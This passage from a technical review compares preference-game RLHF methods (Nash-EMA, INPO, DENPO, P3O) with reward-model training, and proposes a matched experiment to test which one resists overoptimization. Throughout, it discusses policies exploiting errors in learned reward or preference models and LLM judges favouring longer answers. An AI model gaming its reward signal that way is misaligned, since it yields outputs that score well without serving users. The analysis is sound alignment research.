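Gupta and colleagues then repeated the evaluation with a prompt that asked Gemini to favor answers that were helpful but not overly verbose. The win rates of P3O and PRPO against Nash-EMA rose sharply. Nash-EMA's strong result therefore depended on a judge with no instruction to penalize length. This doesn't prove that the longer answers were worse, since some users may want the extra detail.

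The summarization judge's prompt favored brevity from the start, describing a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". Models trained with DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA all produced noticeably longer summaries than those in the data, so this instruction counted against all three. Nash-EMA's answers became longer on both tasks, but its rating suffered mainly where the judge's prompt favored brevity. Some of the pessimistic methods' advantage on summarization may come from this instruction.

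The experiment gives little reason to think that an opponent prevents this kind of drift. Nash-EMA used lists less than REINFORCE did, but the two methods had different learned models as well as different objectives, and either difference could explain this.

P3O and PRPO allow a cleaner comparison of the learned models because they are the same algorithm, except that P3O uses a general preference model and PRPO uses a scalar reward model. P3O did better, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence for general preference models. The two methods share an objective, so the result doesn't show whether the game itself helps. They may also differ in how pessimistic they are, because an adversary can change a pairwise model in more ways than a scalar one, and this complicates the comparison. The paper's confidence bands cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not variation between training runs,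 so a second run might have given a different gap.

### Earlier results

Munos and colleagues had already compared the two approaches on TL;DR, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They trained one policy by reward maximization and several others on a preference model, varying the opponent. In Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, and the mixing weight sets how much the starting model contributes.

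| Training method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Fixed opponent (the starting model) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Nash-EMA, slower average, last policy | 96.1% | 32.0% |
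| Nash-EMA, slower average, averaged policy | 98.0% | 51.0% |

The best Nash-MD policy beat the reward-trained policy 59.8% of the time but did slightly worse than it against the starting model. Someone who compared each policy only with the starting model would have wrongly ranked the reward-trained one higher or, at best, judged the two equal.

The preference-based results also vary too much for the best one to represent them fairly. Of the twelve policies trained on the preference model, only five won at least half their comparisons with the single reward-trained policy. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method's settings closely.

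The comparison with a fixed opponent is more informative, because these policies share a preference model. The policy trained only to beat the starting model lost to the best Nash-MD policy 83.7% of the time. It was also the worst of the trained policies at beating the starting model, even though that was its only goal. It may have exploited errors specific to comparisons with that opponent, which a varied set of opponents would average out. Or its reward may have stopped providing a useful signal once it won almost every comparison. A plot of the policy's win rate under the preference model during training would help to decide between these explanations, but the table includes only the judge's comparisons of trained policies.

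Other early work on preference games relied mainly on chat benchmarks. With Direct Nash Optimization, Rosset and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and a GPT-4 model also judges the benchmark, so the score is not independent of the preferences used in training. Benchmark win rates were also the main evidence for self-play preference optimization, which updates a policy from its empirical win rates, and for iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO).

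Such results show that training against an opponent can produce a good chat model, but not whether this training resists overoptimization, because a policy can finish well above its starting point even after its quality has peaked and started to fall. Controlling for length makes the benchmark a better measure of quality, but the score doesn't show how much longer the answers became.

### What a different regularizer can do

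A reward-based method can become much more robust without an opponent. Huang and colleagues compared DPO with χPO, their version with the added χ² penalty. After four epochs of training with a penalty weight of 0.005, χPO had a win rate of 51.6%, while DPO's was 0.5%. Both methods used the Bradley-Terry model and a fixed dataset, so the difference did not come from a preference game.

At this weight, with rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty alone lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to e^200, while the χ² penalty limits the factor to about 200. The 51-point gap shows how badly DPO fails with a poor setting, and it would be smaller between well-tuned versions, since a developer who tuned DPO would choose a larger weight. Even so, anyone comparing a game with DPO has to rule out that a better penalty would have helped just as much.

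Preference games also depend on their regularizers. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO and with their own method, Direct Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (DENPO). DENPO adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one and searches for opponents that expose parts of the game that have little data. The researchers increased the step size and lowered the KL weight, then measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The starting model scored 34.8%.

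| Step size relative to the default | KL weight | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 58.3% |

These are averages over three training runs. In the last row, INPO fell below the starting model in every run on all four measures that Nan and colleagues report. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, its win rate was 17.7%, compared with 36.4% for the starting model.

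This shows that a preference game can make a model worse, but not that overoptimization was the cause. The benchmark table doesn't include the final policies' scores under the model that supplied the training feedback. If that score rose while the benchmark scores fell, INPO overoptimized, but if both fell, the large steps probably just made training unstable. DENPO's success doesn't identify the cause either, because DENPO changed both the sampling and the regularizer.

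Nan and colleagues also trained a reward-based method called XPO, a version of DPO that encourages the policy to explore. It scored 47.1%, 6.6 points below INPO at its default setting. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model, provided the feedback for both methods, so the preferences behind the training pairs followed a single ranking. INPO's ability to handle cyclic preferences therefore can't explain its lead. The methods' different losses might explain it, and so might their sampling. INPO drew eight responses per prompt from the current policy, while XPO drew eight from the current policy and eight from the reference policy. The results table includes four settings for INPO and one for XPO.

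### Separating the model from the objective

Hosseini and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model under nearly identical conditions, which the policy-training studies above mostly did not do. Both models started from the same 4-billion-parameter language model and learned from the same HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers used them to select responses, not to train a policy. They drew 128 responses to each prompt from an unchanged model, then chose one either by the highest reward or by solving the preference game among the candidates.

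The unchanged model won 47% of comparisons with the answers that people had preferred. Choosing by reward raised this to 64%, and the game raised it to 68%. The main evaluations used 100 prompts per dataset, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to about five points, so the four-point difference between the two methods could easily be chance.

That comparison also changes two things at once, since the second selector has a different model as well as a different objective. Another of their experiments used a single existing preference model to compare the game's solution with the response that had the highest average win rate against the other candidates. As derived earlier, a reward fit ranks responses by this same average when all pairs are equally common.

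| Dataset | One random response | Highest average win rate | Solution of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Most of the improvement came from having a good preference model, and solving the game added one to three points. Hosseini and colleagues found a reason the two rules performed similarly. In 73.8% of their sets of 64 responses, the response with the highest average also beat every other candidate according to the preference model. The game gives such a response all the probability, so the two rules can differ only in the remaining quarter of sets.

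This is useful evidence about how often the objectives disagree in practice, but the experiment optimizes only weakly against the preference model. Choosing among 64 responses can multiply a response's probability by at most 64, which limits the KL divergence to log 64, or 4.2. On TL;DR, the game's win rate rose steadily from 1 to 64 candidates without peaking. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 candidates. A comparison of the two objectives would need to keep increasing optimization until performance under at least one of them starts to decline.

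A trained policy can also look robust because weak optimization gave it little opportunity to exploit the preference model's mistakes, whatever its objective. Hosseini and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for one epoch with Nash-MD-PG, the practical version of Nash-MD. Its score, counting a tie as half a win, rose from 34.2% to 41.5%. Outright wins rose only from 13% to 14%, while ties rose from 42.3% to 55%. Applying the game to 64 responses from the untrained model, with the same preference model, gave a score of 50.5%, so training had used only part of the information available from the preference model.

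### Fresh comparisons and fresh responses

Researchers use "online" for two arrangements that have different effects on overoptimization. In both, the policy writes new responses during training. In the first, people or some other source of true preferences compare those responses, which provides new information about the responses the policy currently favours. In the second, a fixed model judges them, so the policy learns from its current behaviour but the judge's mistakes are not corrected.

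Swamy and colleagues used the first arrangement for both self-play and the reward-model baseline in their control experiments. The baseline did worse when they froze its reward model, so a study that gave fresh comparisons only to self-play would overstate its advantage.

Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting every learned model to a fixed set of human comparisons, but their methods still trained on responses from different sources. REINFORCE and Nash-EMA used responses that the policy generated during training, whereas DPO used only those in the dataset. Comparing DPO, which declined, with Nash-EMA, which plateaued, is therefore a poor test of the game objective. REINFORCE is a better comparison, and like Nash-EMA it levelled off on summarization.

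Nan and colleagues used the second arrangement, with a reward model judging new responses in each of three rounds. The Direct Nash Optimization experiments fall between the two arrangements, because GPT-4 gives more reliable feedback than a small model trained on old comparisons but has its own biases, which stay the same from round to round.

Even accurate judgments of new responses may not be enough if the policy never writes the informative ones. Nan and colleagues prove this for INPO with true preferences. In the game they construct, the duality gap stays above a constant with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

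4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)),

where n is the number of samples in each round and T the number of rounds. With a KL weight of 0.05, the exponential is only 148, so the condition soon fails and the result has little force. With the default weight of 0.0025 from their experiments, it is about 2.7 × 10^43, far more than any training run could sample. INPO nevertheless improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct at that weight, so ordinary prompts are evidently easier than the constructed game. The result still rules out the idea that self-play explores well enough in general because its opponent keeps changing.

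In all the language-model evaluations described above, the judge was also a language model. Changing the judge can affect the results as much as changing the method. In the experiments by Nan and colleagues, INPO's score at the default setting was 53.7% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 45.8% with GPT-4-Turbo, a larger difference than the one between INPO and XPO under either judge. Both judges still ranked INPO above XPO. In the helpfulness experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a few words about verbosity in the judge's prompt changed how well Nash-EMA compared with the pessimistic methods.

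### The missing experiment

The existing experiments include most parts of a proper test, but each omits something important. Hosseini and colleagues matched the learned models but didn't train policies on them. Gupta and colleagues tracked training over time but changed the model and the objective together. A matched experiment would start from the same network, train a scalar model and a pairwise model on the same comparisons, and then use each model with both objectives.

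| Learned model | Fixed opponent | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Maximize the predicted win rate against the starting model | Play the game on predictions computed from reward differences |
| General preference model | Maximize the predicted win rate against the starting model | Play the game on the model's own predictions |

All four versions have payoffs between zero and one, so bounded payoffs couldn't explain a difference between them. A fifth version should maximize the raw reward, which is the standard method. Every policy should start from the same model, use the same training algorithm and generate the same number of responses. The main experiment should keep the comparisons fixed, and a second experiment could then give fresh labels to all five versions.

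Measuring true preferences by collecting human judgments at every stage of every run would be expensive, so researchers would probably follow Gao and colleagues and use a large "gold" model instead. If that model were a scalar reward model, the true preferences would satisfy Bradley-Terry exactly, giving the scalar proxy an unfair advantage. The gold model should therefore compare responses in pairs and be able to produce cycles. People could check a sample of its judgments, answering separate questions about quality and length so that longer answers aren't mistaken for better ones.

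The researchers would record each policy's win rate against the same rivals at regular intervals, measured with both its proxy and the gold model. The rivals should include the starting model, the policies from the other versions, and a policy trained under the gold model to beat the one being tested. That last rival would give only a rough estimate of the worst-case win rate, because training may not find the strongest opponent. The researchers should compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, not at equal KL weight, and continue training until the gold win rate starts to fall.

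If the game's changing opponent protects against overoptimization, the two policies trained through the game should reach a higher or later peak than the two trained against a fixed opponent, whichever learned model they use. If the advantage comes from the preference model, the two policies trained with it should outperform the two trained with the reward model, which is a difference between the rows of the table. A benefit only from combining the preference model with the game would suggest that preference cycles matter.

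The experiment would also have to be large enough to detect modest effects. If one policy truly beats another 54% of the time, researchers need about 1,200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would also need several training runs for each version, because they can't measure how much the result depends on the random seed by adding prompts.
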